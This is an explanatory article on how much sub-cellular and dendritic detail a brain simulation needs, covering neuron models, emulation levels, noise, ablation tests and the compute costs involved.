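# How Much Sub-Cellular Detail a Brain Simulation Needs, and What It Costs in Compute

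## Neurons, the models of them, and how computing cost is measured

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates the electrical activity of a brain's cells over time, using equations for how each cell responds to its inputs. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals, and roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated a network of that size on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, using about the simplest neuron models available. Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain are often near an exaflop, or 10^18 arithmetic operations per second, but they depend on how much of each neuron the program models. Most simulations leave out many of a real neuron's working parts.

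### How a neuron works

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive most of its input, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries its output. The membrane around the cell is a good insulator, and at rest the voltage inside is roughly 65 millivolts lower than outside. Pumps in the membrane maintain this difference by keeping sodium concentrated outside the cell and potassium inside. Ion channels are proteins that form pores through the membrane. Most let through mainly one kind of charged atom, and many open or close as the voltage changes. Positive charge flows in through open sodium channels, which raises the voltage, and out through open potassium channels, which lowers it.

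Each input at a synapse slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell, and these changes add together as they spread towards the cell body. The cell fires a spike, or action potential, when the voltage reaches a threshold, normally between −55 and −50 millivolts according to the textbook chapter *Model Neurons*. The spike is a voltage swing of about 100 millivolts that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the axon. At the far end it opens calcium channels. Calcium flows in and causes vesicles, small packets of chemical transmitter, to fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap between the cells, where the transmitter binds to receptors on the next neuron. The review *Pathogenic synergy* describes this process and adds that calcium also triggers the lasting changes in synaptic strength that support learning. Anything inside the cell that alters calcium could therefore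 affect both signalling and memory.

One example is mitochondria, the organelles (internal structures with their own membranes) that make most of a neuron's ATP, the molecule that carries usable energy in cells. In *Mechanisms and roles of mitochondrial localisation and dynamics in neuronal function*, Seager, Lee and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that a neuron uses 7.1 × 10^8 ATP molecules to fire a single spike and recover from it. They also note that the brain uses about 20% of the body's oxygen with about 2% of its mass. In one set of experiments they review, glycolysis, a simpler pathway outside the mitochondria, supplied enough ATP for silent nerve terminals, but stimulated terminals also needed the mitochondria.

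Mitochondria also take up calcium. The fluid in a resting nerve terminal contains calcium at about 100 nanomolar. When the neuron depolarises, the level rises 10- to 20-fold, and nearby mitochondria absorb a considerable part of the excess. Blocking that uptake makes the level fall more slowly. Mitochondria are small and sparse in axons, and longer and more tightly packed in dendrites. Between 10 and 40% of them are moving at any time.

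The other organelle that matters here is the endoplasmic reticulum, a membrane network that makes and transports proteins. Karagas and Venkatachalam (2019), in *Roles for the Endoplasmic Reticulum in Regulation of Neuronal Calcium Homeostasis*, describe it as the largest store of calcium inside the cell, with roles in transmitter release and synaptic plasticity. It can absorb a signal, and it can also amplify one, because a small rise in calcium outside the store can make it release more. *The Unfolded Protein Response*, a review of stress in this organelle, discusses this process, which is called calcium-induced calcium release. The endoplasmic reticulum also touches the mitochondria at many points, though Tsuboi and Hirabayashi (2021), in *New insights into the regulation of synaptic transmission and plasticity*, wrote that researchers knew little about what those contacts do.

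### Point neurons

Models of neurons come in two families. A point neuron has no spatial extent, so all its inputs sum at one place. A compartment model divides the cell's branches into many short segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels.

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron (LIF) is the simplest common spiking point neuron. The *Integrate-And-Fire Models* section of *Neuronal Dynamics*, an online textbook, derives it from an electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge, like a capacitor of capacitance $C$, and leaks it, like a resistor of resistance $R$. An input current $I(t)$ divides between the two, which gives

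$$\tau_m \frac{du}{dt} = -[u(t) - u_{rest}] + R\,I(t), \qquad \tau_m = RC.$$

Here $u$ is the voltage and $u_{rest}$ its resting value. The time constant $\tau_m$, about 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron, sets how quickly the cell forgets an input. A rule supplies the spikes:

$$\text{when } u \text{ reaches } \vartheta: \text{ record a spike and set } u \text{ to } u_r, \quad u_r < \vartheta.$$

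The modeller stipulates a spike when the voltage reaches the threshold $\vartheta$, because the voltage equation doesn't produce one, and then restarts the voltage from the reset value $u_r$. The textbook's justification is that a given neuron's spikes all have roughly the same shape, so only their timing can carry information.

*Model Neurons* gives example values for the equation: a resting voltage of −65 millivolts, a threshold of −50, a reset of −70, a time constant of 10 milliseconds and a resistance of 10 megohms. A steady current of 1 nanoampere moves the voltage towards −55 millivolts, which is below the threshold, so the cell does not fire. A current of 2 nanoamperes moves it towards −45, which is above the threshold. The voltage then takes 10 × ln(25/5), or about 16 milliseconds, to rise from reset to threshold, so the cell fires about 62 times a second.

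Many real neurons gradually fire more slowly under a steady current, which this model cannot reproduce. Modellers usually fix this by adding a conductance that jumps at every spike and then decays over perhaps 100 milliseconds. This lets the model neuron adapt without representing the molecules responsible, but it adds a second state variable (a quantity that the program must store and update).

### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

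Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a fuller account of the spike in 1952, from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. In the notation of EPFL's *Hodgkin-Huxley Model*, a textbook section by Gerstner and Kistler (2002), the voltage obeys

$$C\frac{du}{dt} = -g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(u - E_{Na}) - g_K\,n^4\,(u - E_K) - g_L\,(u - E_L) + I(t).$$

The three terms with a minus sign are the sodium current, the potassium current and a general leak. Each $g$ is the conductance with every channel of that type open, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that current changes direction: about +50 millivolts for sodium and −77 for potassium. The gating variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ run between 0 and 1 and determine what fraction of the channels is open. All three follow an equation of the same form, with $x$ standing for any of them:

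$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{x - x_0(u)}{\tau_x(u)}.$$

That is, each variable drifts towards a target $x_0$ at a speed set by $\tau_x$, and both depend on the voltage.

The spike arises because the gating variables change at different speeds. When an input raises the voltage, $m$ rises quickly and opens sodium channels. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels. The slower variable $h$ then closes these channels while $n$, also slow, opens the potassium channels, and the voltage falls below its resting level before recovering. In Gerstner and Kistler's example, a one-millisecond pulse of 7.0 microamperes per square centimetre triggers a spike, but a pulse of 6.9 does not. The threshold, which an LIF modeller sets explicitly, follows here from the equations, though it is strictly a very steep transition rather than a sharp cutoff.

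The Hodgkin-Huxley model has four state variables, compared with one for the LIF neuron. It is still a point neuron if the whole cell shares a single voltage. People now read the equations as a description of ion channels, but according to the history *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, Hodgkin and Huxley's papers never referred to channels. They fitted equations to currents, and those equations reproduced the spike and its travel along the axon before anyone had identified the channels.

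### Joining compartments

A long, thin branch does not have one voltage, since an input at its tip has faded by the time it reaches the cell body. A compartment model handles this by cutting the branch into segments short enough that the voltage hardly varies within each. For segment $k$ of an unbranched cable,

$$c\,\frac{du_k}{dt} = -i_k + \frac{I_k}{A_k} + g_{k,k+1}(u_{k+1} - u_k) + g_{k,k-1}(u_{k-1} - u_k),$$

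where $c$ is the capacitance per unit area, $i_k$ collects the channel and synaptic currents through that patch of membrane, and $I_k/A_k$ is any current from an electrode, divided by the segment's area. The last two terms join the segments. They are currents along the inside of the branch, each proportional to the voltage difference between neighbours. For equal segments of radius $a$ and length $L$, filled with fluid of resistivity $r$, the coupling is $g = a/(2rL^2)$, so thick branches share their voltage more readily than thin ones. Where a branch forks, the segment at the fork has three such terms.

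Models of this kind use from a few compartments to thousands. *Model Neurons* gives the example of a 4-millimetre stretch of axon divided into 100 compartments, each with Hodgkin–Huxley currents, for a total of 400 state variables. A spike started at one end travels along the axon at about 2 metres per second.

### Two meanings of "sub-cellular"

For all that detail, a standard compartment model contains no organelles. Its state variables are voltages and gating variables, sometimes with a calcium concentration. Where calcium does appear, the treatment can be very brief. *Model Neurons* includes a model of a neuron from the circuit that controls chewing in lobsters and crabs, and its calcium obeys

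$$\frac{d[Ca]}{dt} = -\gamma\, i_{Ca} - \frac{[Ca]}{\tau_{Ca}}.$$

The first term represents calcium entering through channels, with $\gamma$ converting current to concentration. The second represents calcium removal, with a time constant $\tau_{Ca}$ of 200 milliseconds. In a living cell, membrane pumps, mitochondria and the endoplasmic reticulum all remove calcium from the fluid, but the model combines their effects in $\tau_{Ca}$. The model also leaves out energy. It holds $E_{Na}$ and $E_K$ constant, which assumes that the pumps always maintain the ion gradients and that ATP never runs short.

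News coverage can give the impression that brain simulations include structures such as mitochondria. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The caption to its video advertised "sub-cellular resolution" and explained that the simulation captures ion flows and membrane voltage within the many compartments of each neuron. Asianet Newsable, a news site, turned this into "sub-cellular processes like ion flows and membrane voltage changes". Both descriptions are accurate, since a segment of dendrite is smaller than a cell, but neither refers to mitochondria. The word "compartment" also causes confusion, because biologists such as Seager and colleagues use it for something larger than a segment, the axon or the dendrites as a whole.

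### Measuring the cost

A computer updates a simulated neuron's voltage in discrete steps. The time step $dt$ is the simulated time between two updates, often 0.1 milliseconds or less because a spike lasts only about one millisecond. BindsNET's *Neural model specifications*, the documentation of a software package for spiking networks, shows how to compute the leak in an LIF neuron by subtracting the resting voltage, multiplying by a decay factor $\exp(-dt/\tau)$, and adding the resting voltage back. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds and a time constant $\tau$ of 10 milliseconds, the factor is 0.99. The leak takes three floating-point operations, or FLOPs, and adding the input and comparing the result with the threshold brings the total to about five.

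Ignoring synapses, simulating a network of 1,000 such neurons for one second, or 10,000 time steps, takes 1,000 × 5 × 10,000 = 50 million FLOPs. FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine completes per second. A machine that sustains 10 million FLOP/s would take five seconds to run this simulation, a slowdown factor of 5. Running it in real time would require 50 million FLOP/s. Halving the time step doubles the number of operations.

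Large simulations have often run far slower than the brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists one on Japan's K computer, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, that took 2,481.66 seconds (about 41 minutes) to simulate one second. A program can also run far below its machine's peak rate. Feng and colleagues sustained 24.44 petaflop/s on 18,432 computing nodes, roughly 1% of their combined peak of about 2,200 petaflop/s. Much of the work in such a simulation is fetching synapses from memory and sending spikes between processors, which FLOP/s does not measure.

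### The question

If a faithful simulation must include mitochondria because they affect neurons, the exaflop figure may be too low. An exaflop spread over 100 trillion synapses, at 0.1-millisecond steps, allows one operation per synapse per step. Tracking one more quantity at every synapse, with a single operation per step, would require a second exaflop. But a quantity that changes over 200 milliseconds, as calcium does in the lobster model, hardly changes in one step, so a program might be able to update it far less often.

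Even if an organelle affects a neuron's behaviour, a simulation does not necessarily need to include it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that also sorts possible simulations by level of detail, compare this to software that emulates an old computer. The software reproduces the processor and memory but ignores the underlying electronics, although the original machine could not have run without them. To emulate an analogue video effect, however, a programmer may have to simulate the electronics in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom call it "a crucial issue" which properties of the brain can be reproduced without simulating the underlying detail and which cannot. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation*, still list the question as unresolved and regard it as strictly empirical, to be answered by building models and testing them against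 experiments.

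## Setting what the simulation must reproduce

Whether a brain simulation needs mitochondria depends on what the simulation is for. Producing one second of sleep-like activity and remembering a particular person's childhood have very different requirements, and no experiment can show whether mitochondria are needed until the modeller chooses a purpose. That choice has three parts: the output the simulation must reproduce (the target), how far that output may differ from the real brain's (the tolerance), and how long it must stay within the tolerance (the time span).

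*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) compares choosing a brain model's level of detail to weather forecasting. A forecaster who extrapolates from the temperature and rainfall of previous days might predict the same weather for tomorrow as one who simulates air currents in detail. The atmosphere has no built-in level of description that makes one of these methods correct. Linssen and Koene expect the detailed forecast to be more accurate in conditions it wasn't tuned for, and this is also the main reason to add detail to a brain model.

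### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of description. They put this formally. Let $x$ be the state of the brain, $I$ its input and $O$ its output, so that

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

The rule $f$ moves the brain's state forward by one step, and $g$ turns the state into output. A second system simulates the brain if it gives the same output, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same input. It emulates the brain if its update rule is also the same as $f$, apart from a relabelling of the states.

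Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up a memory. An emulation would retrieve the real memory or report that there was none.

The definition of emulation applies "at some chosen level", so it does not by itself require organelles. An emulation at the level of ion channels has to reproduce the channels accurately, but it can treat anything below them in any way that works. Zanichelli and colleagues are stricter. Their minimum for calling a model an emulation includes compartment models, synaptic connections that grow and disappear, and microsecond time resolution. By that standard, the human-scale network that Feng and colleagues ran is a simulation rather than an emulation. The minimum fits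 poorly with Zanichelli and colleagues' own view that only experiments can show which variables are essential, since an experiment might show that point neurons are enough for some targets. They keep this minimum separate from faithfulness, which they would measure by comparing a model's predictions with a biological reference.

### From typical activity to one person's memories

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange their success criteria in a rough hierarchy. The first levels are a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two, none of which is a working model. A "functional brain emulation" must produce a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness. A "species generic" emulation must show the full range of the species' behaviour and be able to learn. An "individual" emulation must behave more like one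 particular brain than like any other, and must keep most of that brain's memories and skills. If the brain belonged to an animal, people who knew the animal should be able to recognise the emulation.

Further criteria are that the simulation fills a social role such as a job, has conscious experiences, and is the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom set these aside because all three are poorly understood and hard to test.

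Sub-cellular processes get harder to leave out as the criteria become more demanding. A few seconds of activity might be enough to show slow-wave sleep, and the simulation doesn't need to learn anything in that time. A species-generic emulation must adapt over long periods, so it must include the slow chemistry that changes synapses. An individual emulation also needs the right starting values, which are a matter of measurement more than simulation. The modeller may need to know the strength of each synapse in that brain without having to simulate the chemistry that set it.

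### Where mitochondria would enter

The roadmap also sorts models into eleven levels by how much detail they represent, adapting a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Each level from 4 to 10 includes everything in the previous level and adds more detail.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
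| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Average activity of populations of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, voltages and ion concentrations, in compartment models |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and transmitters in each compartment |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
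| 9 | Locations of those complexes, and the internal geometry of the cell |
| 10 | Individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

No entry mentions mitochondria, but different aspects of them would enter the simulation at different levels. A level 5 model can include their uptake of calcium as part of a general removal term, as the lobster model in the previous section does. The energy they supply first becomes a variable at level 6, because ATP is a metabolite. Only at level 9 can a mitochondrion have a position and a shape, and move along an axon or touch the endoplasmic reticulum. Including mitochondria can therefore mean at least three different additions, which need very different amounts of compute. The roadmap estimates that going from level 4 to level 6 alone raises the demand from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

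In an informal poll at the workshop on how much resolution whole brain emulation would require, the consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about high-level models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but that most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 and 5 once people understood the basics. Fiala argued that capturing what is specific to an individual brain takes at least level 4, while others put the minimum at level 5. Fully capturing the contributions of ion channels, signalling molecules inside the cell, adaptation in proteins and the randomness of synapses probably takes level 6 or a more detailed level.

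The poll is weak evidence. The roadmap names only 13 participants, and they were asked about "emulation" in general, with no agreed target or time span. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) later surveyed 312 neuroscientists on a narrower question, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than of molecular or sub-cellular details. But a majority also thought that recovering a memory from a preserved brain would require reading out the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Response rates were low, at 12% among specialists in memory storage and 7% among the rest. The survey also concerns how a brain stores a memory, which may involve fewer processes than forming one.

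### Scale separation

A simulation can safely leave out a system's small parts when the system has scale separation, meaning that its larger or slower behaviour can be predicted without tracking the smaller or faster parts. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, which contains an enormous number of atoms interacting with light. The patterns of light inside it are called modes, and physicists can simulate their growth and decay using equations for the modes alone. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation. Its small motions continually affect the large ones, so predicting the large ones requires simulating everything.

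Nobody has shown which of these the brain resembles, or at what level a separation might lie. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest the synapse as one candidate, where a simple model of how signals and synaptic strengths change could replace the detailed chemistry. Another is the step from individual molecules to concentrations. They assume that some such level exists, and accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without one.

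They also note, as a reason for doubt, that experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating single neurons. Small disturbances can evidently affect behaviour under the right conditions. But a train of spikes is a large event on the scale of a cell's interior, so this does not show that a fluctuation in one mitochondrion's ATP output would affect behaviour too.

Processes are often easier to separate by timescale than by size. A spike takes about a millisecond and changes in gene expression take minutes to hours, so a simulation of one second can treat gene expression as fixed. A simulation of one month has to let gene expression vary, but could update it far less often than the voltage. Mitochondria are harder to classify this way, because they absorb calcium while a neuron is firing but also supply energy and move about over much longer periods.

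### The noise floor

A brain's activity varies between repeats of the same situation, and the size of this variation, called the noise floor, limits how accurate a simulation needs to be. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even a three-neuron system can be chaotic, meaning that two copies with slightly different starting states drift apart until they have little in common. If brains are chaotic, no model can follow one spike by spike for long. Sandberg and Bostrom propose requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise floor. The model's activity would then be practically indistinguishable from something the real brain might have done.

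London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated this variation from the effect of one extra spike in a single neuron. They recorded from neurons in living rats' barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. One added spike led to about 28 additional spikes among the cells that neuron connects to. Their theoretical analysis showed that amplification on this scale makes each cell's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus. A typical neuron at rest is only 10 to 15 millivolts below its threshold, so these fluctuations can easily determine whether it fires at a given moment.

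London and colleagues concluded that a cortex this noisy could compute reliably in only two ways. It could use a rate code, which carries information in the number of spikes over some period rather than in their exact timing. Or it could produce very large, fast rises in voltage that stand out from the noise, but the researchers rarely saw these in their recordings. If the cortex mainly uses a rate code, a simulation can get individual spike times wrong as long as it gets the rates right.

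Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, used a detailed model of 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses from rat cortex. They saved the model's complete state and restarted it from there twice, changing only the random numbers that determine events such as whether a synapse releases transmitter. Within 20 milliseconds, the average voltage difference between the two runs had passed half its eventual value. When they removed the randomness and added a single spike to one neuron, the runs still diverged, though more slowly. Even a tiny pulse of current, which at first moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds, eventually made the runs diverge.

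A simulation with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds can easily misplace a spike by that much. Its rounding errors alone would eventually make its activity diverge from that of the brain it copies, even if it modeled mitochondria.

However, Nolte and colleagues also found that weak input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex, could briefly overcome the chaos and make neurons fire reliably, with millisecond precision. How closely a simulation must match spike times therefore depends on which activity it is meant to reproduce, even within one piece of cortex. It can't reproduce exact timing in spontaneous activity, but it may be reasonable to require this for the response to a touch.

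More recent experiments also suggest that a few spikes can matter for a short while. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to trigger a handful of extra spikes in single neurons of awake mice. About 15% of the neighbouring neurons they recorded fired more over the next 132 milliseconds or so, and fewer than 1% fired less. A classifier using only the neighbours' activity was about 60% accurate at identifying which of up to ten neurons the light had hit, compared with 10 to 25% for guessing. The information disappeared soon after stimulation ended. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as evidence against a strict division between rate codes and synchrony codes.

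Neuroscientists disagree about the noise floor. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* summarises the view of some that much of the apparent noise reflects hidden brain states and factors the experimenter did not control. In alert monkeys, for example, activity in the visual cortex varies less between repeated trials when the eyes make fewer small movements. If this view is right, measurements from repeated trials overstate the noise, and anyone who judges a simulation against them would accept errors they should reject.

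### Choosing tests

To apply a tolerance to a target such as "normal waking activity", we first have to define it as a set of measurements. Linssen and Koene propose using batteries of functional tests, and define fidelity as how closely the model's results match the original's. For networks, the tests would cover how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes are distributed, how strongly their firing is correlated, and how the network responds to stimuli. For whole brains, they suggest many of the tests that psychologists give to people, such as finding a way through a maze or naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, along with questions about personal memories. A higher score is not necessarily better, since an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have trouble reading.

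Neither purpose has a standard battery of tests or an agreed passing score. Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, they say the effects of cell metabolism on behaviour could be very hard to detect without a test designed to look for them. A simulation without mitochondria might therefore pass an ordinary battery, so the tests should include conditions in which energy could plausibly run short, such as long periods of intense firing.

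### The decision rule

With the target, tolerance and time span in place, the rule for any sub-cellular process is to include it if holding it constant shifts the target output beyond the tolerance within the time span. Testing this means running a detailed model many times with the process intact and many times with the process fixed at its normal value. If $\bar{O}_{full}$ and $\bar{O}_{held}$ are the average outputs of the two sets of runs, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $T$ is the time span, the process belongs in the simulation when

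$$\left|\bar{O}_{full}(t) - \bar{O}_{held}(t)\right| > \varepsilon \quad \text{for some } t \le T.$$

An ablation test compares a system with a process intact to the same system with that process removed or held constant. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a similar test in their chapter on validation, where a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution is used to find how far simpler models can depart from it before the effects become noticeable. Nolte and colleagues ran ablation tests on the sources of noise in their simulation. When they fed each neuron a fixed recording of its input spikes, so that the network could no longer amplify small differences, the voltages varied less between runs. They concluded that random transmitter release is a critical source of the variability and that the network's chaotic dynamics amplify it.

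To test whether a simulation needs mitochondria, it is usually better to hold their effects constant than to remove them. A neuron that loses its main source of ATP eventually stops working, so a removal test would count mitochondria as necessary in every simulation, along with the heart and lungs. Most neuron models already assume a steady energy supply, so the test should check whether the real supply varies enough to change the output. For calcium, the test should hold constant the rule by which mitochondria absorb it, since the amount they absorb depends on how much comes in.

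Averaging over repeats can reveal errors smaller than the noise floor, so setting $\varepsilon$ equal to that floor, though a natural choice, can let detectable errors through. Suppose a neuron fires 5 spikes in a second on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between repeats, and that holding ATP constant raises the average to 5.5. The change is undetectable in a single second, but over 100 repeats the uncertainty in the average falls to 2/√100, or 0.2 spikes, and the shift of 0.5 becomes visible. Because random errors tend to cancel over a long run and errors in a consistent direction don't, a process that slightly changes the average release probability at every synapse could matter more than one that makes release a little more erratic.

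One weakness of the rule is that it tests one process at a time. Linssen and Koene warn that effects too subtle to notice individually could interact strongly, so two processes that each seem safe to leave out might not be safe to leave out together. Another difficulty is that no one has a trustworthy gold-standard model of a human brain. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. They would collect complete data on structure, activity and molecules from the same individual animals, then use the resulting models to find out which details are essential before attempting a mammal.

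### Three targets

For one second of resting activity, the simulation should reproduce firing rates, the irregularity of spikes and the correlations between neurons. Gene expression, the growth of new branches and the movement of mitochondria hardly progress in a second, so a modeller can hold them constant. ATP can probably be held constant too, at least while the neurons are not very active. Calcium levels can rise and fall within a few hundred milliseconds, so they should be allowed to vary, though a fixed rate of removal may be enough. The simulation would probably also need short-term plasticity, which begins within tens of milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it very likely that an emulation needs this plasticity, which would add one to three state variables per synapse.

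An hour of behaviour requires different measurements, such as error rates and reaction times on a series of tasks. Long-term plasticity now matters, since people remember what they did half an hour ago. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation whose synapses never changed would be "a severely confused mind", unable to form new long-term memories. Some neurons will also fire hard for minutes at a time, and an ablation test done at rest can't show whether their energy supply kept up, so the test has to cover the heaviest load in the hour.

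Over a month of learning, many parts of the brain that a shorter simulation can treat as constant begin to change. Some of the spines on which synapses sit change within hours or days, although most are stable for months, and dendrites can grow and retract branches. New neurons take more than a week to have an effect, so Sandberg and Bostrom would ignore them only in an emulation meant to run for a few days. Small errors also have time to build up. A synapse that gained 1% too much strength each day, with no correction, would be about 35% too strong after 30 days.

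Even over long periods, the detail a simulation needs depends on which output the modeller measures. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe experiments in which blocking protein synthesis during training or shortly afterwards disrupted memory formation, but blocking it six or more days later had no effect on recall. By the decision rule, a simulation of an animal learning a task would have to include protein synthesis or a substitute for it, while a simulation of the same animal recalling the task a week later could leave it out.

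## Choosing between point neurons and compartment models

A neuron's branches, like its organelles, should be included in the simulation if leaving them out changes the target output by more than the tolerance. A modeller has to decide whether to include branches before considering mitochondria, because a point neuron can represent an ATP shortage throughout the cell but not one in a single branch.

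### What a point neuron leaves out

In a point neuron, two synapses of equal strength are interchangeable. In a dendrite, the effect of a synapse depends on where it sits and what its neighbours are doing. This is true even of a dendrite that behaves as a plain cable. An excitatory synapse opens a conductance, and the current through it shrinks as the local voltage approaches about 0 millivolts. Suppose a segment rests at −65 millivolts, has a leak conductance $g_L$, and exchanges no current with its neighbours. A synaptic conductance $g_s$ then raises its steady voltage by

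$$\Delta V = \frac{g_s}{g_L + g_s} \times 65 \text{ millivolts}.$$

If $g_s$ is half of $g_L$, one synapse raises the voltage by about 22 millivolts. Two such synapses on the same segment raise it by 32.5 millivolts, well short of the 43 they would produce if their effects simply added, because each reduces the current through the other. On separate branches they would interfere much less, so scattered inputs have a larger combined effect in a plain cable.

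NMDA receptors can favour clustered ones. These receptors respond to glutamate, the cortex's main excitatory transmitter, but magnesium ions block their pores until the voltage rises. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, simulated them with a standard model by Jahr and Stevens. In that model the unblocked fraction at a voltage of $V$ millivolts is

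$$B(V) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{[\mathrm{Mg}]}{3.57}\, e^{-\gamma V}},$$

where $[\mathrm{Mg}]$ is the magnesium concentration in millimolar and $\gamma$ was 0.08 per millivolt in their simulations. At 1 millimolar, about 2% of the conductance is available at −65 millivolts, 13% at −40 and 42% at −20. Neighbouring synapses that are active together therefore unblock each other's receptors, and the extra current raises the voltage further. The result can be an NMDA spike, a large local voltage rise that mostly stays within one branch. The same inputs scattered across the tree might not produce one.

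NMDA currents also last longer, which gives inputs more time to combine. In the simulations they decayed over about 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 for currents through AMPA receptors, which respond to the same transmitter.

A single cell can produce many of these local events at once. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reviews simulations of pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons. A modeled human cell from layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex, could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at the same time, while the equivalent rat cell could produce 14.

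The same review describes a dendritic response that no simple sum can imitate. In the upper dendrite of a modelled human cell, a calcium spike occurs when either of two input pathways is active, but not when both are. *Dendrites and Efficiency* gives the reason: these spikes are largest when the stimulus just reaches threshold, and stronger stimuli dampen them. Logicians call this operation "exclusive or". A unit that adds two inputs with weights $w_X$ and $w_Y$ and compares the total with a positive threshold $\theta$ would need

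$$w_X \ge \theta, \qquad w_Y \ge \theta, \qquad w_X + w_Y < \theta,$$

and no weights satisfy all three conditions. The cell body of the same modelled neuron fires for either input or both, so two parts of one cell apply different rules to the same pair of inputs.

The order of inputs also matters. Beniaguev and colleagues simulated one branch of a mouse pyramidal cell with nine synapses along it and activated them in different sequences. The voltage at the cell body depended on the sequence, whereas a point neuron with nine equal synapses would give the same response to every order. A small artificial network trained on random inputs predicted the peak voltage with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for an index from earlier research based only on how consistently the activity moved along the branch.

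### Copying one cell with an artificial network

A simulation needs these effects only if they change the spikes the cell sends out. One way to measure how much they matter is to see how large an artificial neural network has to be to copy the cell. Each unit in such a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, roughly as a point neuron does. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 result by Poirazi and Mel in which copying a pyramidal cell took two layers of units, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. Studies of that period tried to match the cell's average firing rate, while Beniaguev and colleagues tried to match the timing of individual spikes to the millisecond.

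Beniaguev and colleagues started with an LIF neuron that had 100 synapses. An artificial network with a single hidden unit, given the previous 80 milliseconds of input, copied it almost perfectly. They then used a detailed compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from rat cortex, published by Hay and colleagues in 2011. The model has 12 types of ion channel in its dendrites and a zone high in the dendritic tree that can fire calcium spikes. Beniaguev and colleagues sent random spike trains to synapses all over the tree. They trained networks to predict, from the inputs alone, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would spike in each millisecond.

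An extensive search through ordinary networks, both deep and wide, found none that fitted well. A temporal convolutional network, whose units take input from a window of time, did fit well with seven layers of 128 units. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the research centre where the three worked, estimates that one cortical neuron is equivalent to about 600 to 900 artificial point neurons. It leaves open which of these abilities the brain uses.

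The researchers measured spike prediction by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond that contains a spike than to a random one that does not. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, and the seven-layer network reached 0.9911. Its predictions of the voltage between spikes had a root-mean-square error of 0.71 millivolts and explained 94.6% of the variance.

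Because spikes are rare, a model with an AUC this close to 1 can still predict many wrong spikes relative to the number of real ones. The copy of the LIF neuron scored even higher, 0.9971, for a cell that fired 2.1 times a second. At the cutoff the researchers chose, it predicted a spike in 0.2% of the milliseconds that had none, which is about two wrong spikes a second, or as many as the cell's real ones. Many of these were probably real spikes predicted slightly early or late, since predicted and actual spikes mostly lined up within several milliseconds. A simulation that only has to match firing rates could tolerate such timing errors, but one that must place spikes to within a millisecond could not.

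Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the detailed model, leaving only AMPA receptors at its excitatory synapses. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units now matched the seven-layer network's earlier performance, with an AUC of 0.9913. A single hidden unit was still not enough, so the branches and their other channels contribute something, but NMDA receptors account for most of the network depth needed to reproduce the cell. Without these receptors, the trained network also gave almost no weight to inputs on the apical tuft, the branches farthest from the cell body, although those inputs mattered when the receptors were present. Leaving out NMDA receptors could therefore unintentionally make a whole region of this cell irrelevant.

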